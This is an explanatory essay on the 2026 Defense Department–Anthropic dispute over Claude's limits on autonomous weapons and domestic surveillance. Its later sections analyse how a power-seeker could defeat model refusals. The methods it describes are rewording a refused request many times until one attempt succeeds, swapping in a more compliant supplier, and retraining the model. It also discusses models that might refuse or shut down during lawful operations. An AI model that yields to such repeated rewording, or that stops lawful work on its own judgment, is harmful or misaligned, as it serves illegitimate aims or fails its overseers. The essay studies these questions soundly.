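A government that dislikes the limits on an AI system can ask its developer to remove them. The US Defense Department did this in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude.

The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Defense Department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

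Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that could apply even if the law were perfect. On surveillance, Anthropic thought the law was inadequate, because AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might be allowed to collect several kinds of data separately, and an AI system could then combine them into a detailed record of millions of people's lives.

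The department held that the law and the elected commander in chief, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

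This is a serious argument, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives and other companies might impose worse limits. But "lawful" is a weak limit if the executive branch decides what it means. Until a court rules otherwise, an agency can treat any use its lawyers approve as lawful, as the department did with the boat strikes.

The dispute then moved quickly:

1. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses".
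2. On February 27, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.
3. On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.
4. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, but that the department was free to choose another supplier.
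5. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the department under the other law.

Lin doubted that the department really considered Anthropic dangerous. It had given the company a top-secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in place. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, a senior department official wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

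The appeals court was more willing to defer to the department. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

One of the two designations therefore still stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take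 the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was mostly about a company's refusal rather than a model's. The two bans existed only in the contract. According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model the department had already deployed.

The appeals court's concern applies more directly to a model that decides for itself when to refuse. A commander needs to know that such a model will not stop working in the middle of a lawful operation. The department already tests each new version before approving it, so a partial solution would be to agree in advance on which orders a model should refuse and include them in those tests.

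### Copying, pressuring and replacing a model

An AI system has no career to protect and does not have to face an angry minister. If some of Milgram's participants kept going because they dreaded a confrontation, a model might refuse more readily because it has less reason to avoid one. But governments can still pressure the companies that make the models, and they may need to frighten only a few executives instead of thousands of officials. Anthropic, for example, told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

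Copies of one model also tend to decide alike, so their refusals are correlated. As with the battalions in the earlier coup example, this helps when stopping a plan takes many refusals. But if the model does not recognize the plan as illegitimate, none of the offices that rely on it will refuse.

A power-seeker can also reword a refused request and ask the model again. Suppose a model wrongly agrees to an illegitimate request only 2% of the time, and each new wording gets an independent response. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one agreement is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An official who received 100 versions of the same illegal order would remember the earlier ones and might call a journalist. A model may start each conversation with no memory of the last, so its refusals offer much less protection unless somebody outside the power-seeker's control records them.

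A government can switch AI suppliers when one refuses, much as it can dismiss officials one after another until one complies. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reports. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

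A leader who can choose freely among models needs only the most compliant one. In Hall's test of five models, DeepSeek resisted only a little over 20% of direct requests. The share that all five models resisted can't be higher than that.

Replacing a supplier does take time and can mean losing useful capabilities. Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, and Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities". In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. But Anthropic never tried to make itself irreplaceable, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

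Suppliers would be harder to replace if they all kept the same limits, much as the Justice Department's leaders were harder to replace when they threatened to resign together. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity. Competing companies have strong reasons to drop their limits, since the first to do so may win the contract.

A statute could remove that incentive by requiring every AI system the government buys to refuse illegal acts. Law-following AI has an advantage here because a legislature is more likely to require obedience to its own laws than to one company's idea of legitimacy. But a leader with a loyal majority could repeal the requirement.

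Developers can also retrain a model until it stops refusing, and Anthropic does not want Claude to resist this kind of control. Askell and colleagues rank human oversight above Claude's other ethical commitments for now, because training might have given a model bad values without anyone noticing. They say this does not mean "blind obedience", even to Anthropic. Claude can refuse a task, but it should not undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it, even when it is confident that it is right.

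That is a sensible precaution against a model with bad values, but it means that a model's refusals last only as long as the people who control its training want them to. The constitution applies to Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic has some specialized models that do not fully fit it, so a version built for a government agency might not refuse the same orders as the public one.

Retraining would also attract less attention than dismissing officials. Departing officials may publish resignation letters or testify in court, but the government could replace a model through a routine software update, and the old version would make no public statement. An outside auditor who gave every new version the same set of illegal orders could notice that the refusals had stopped, but only if the government let the auditor test the version it actually used.
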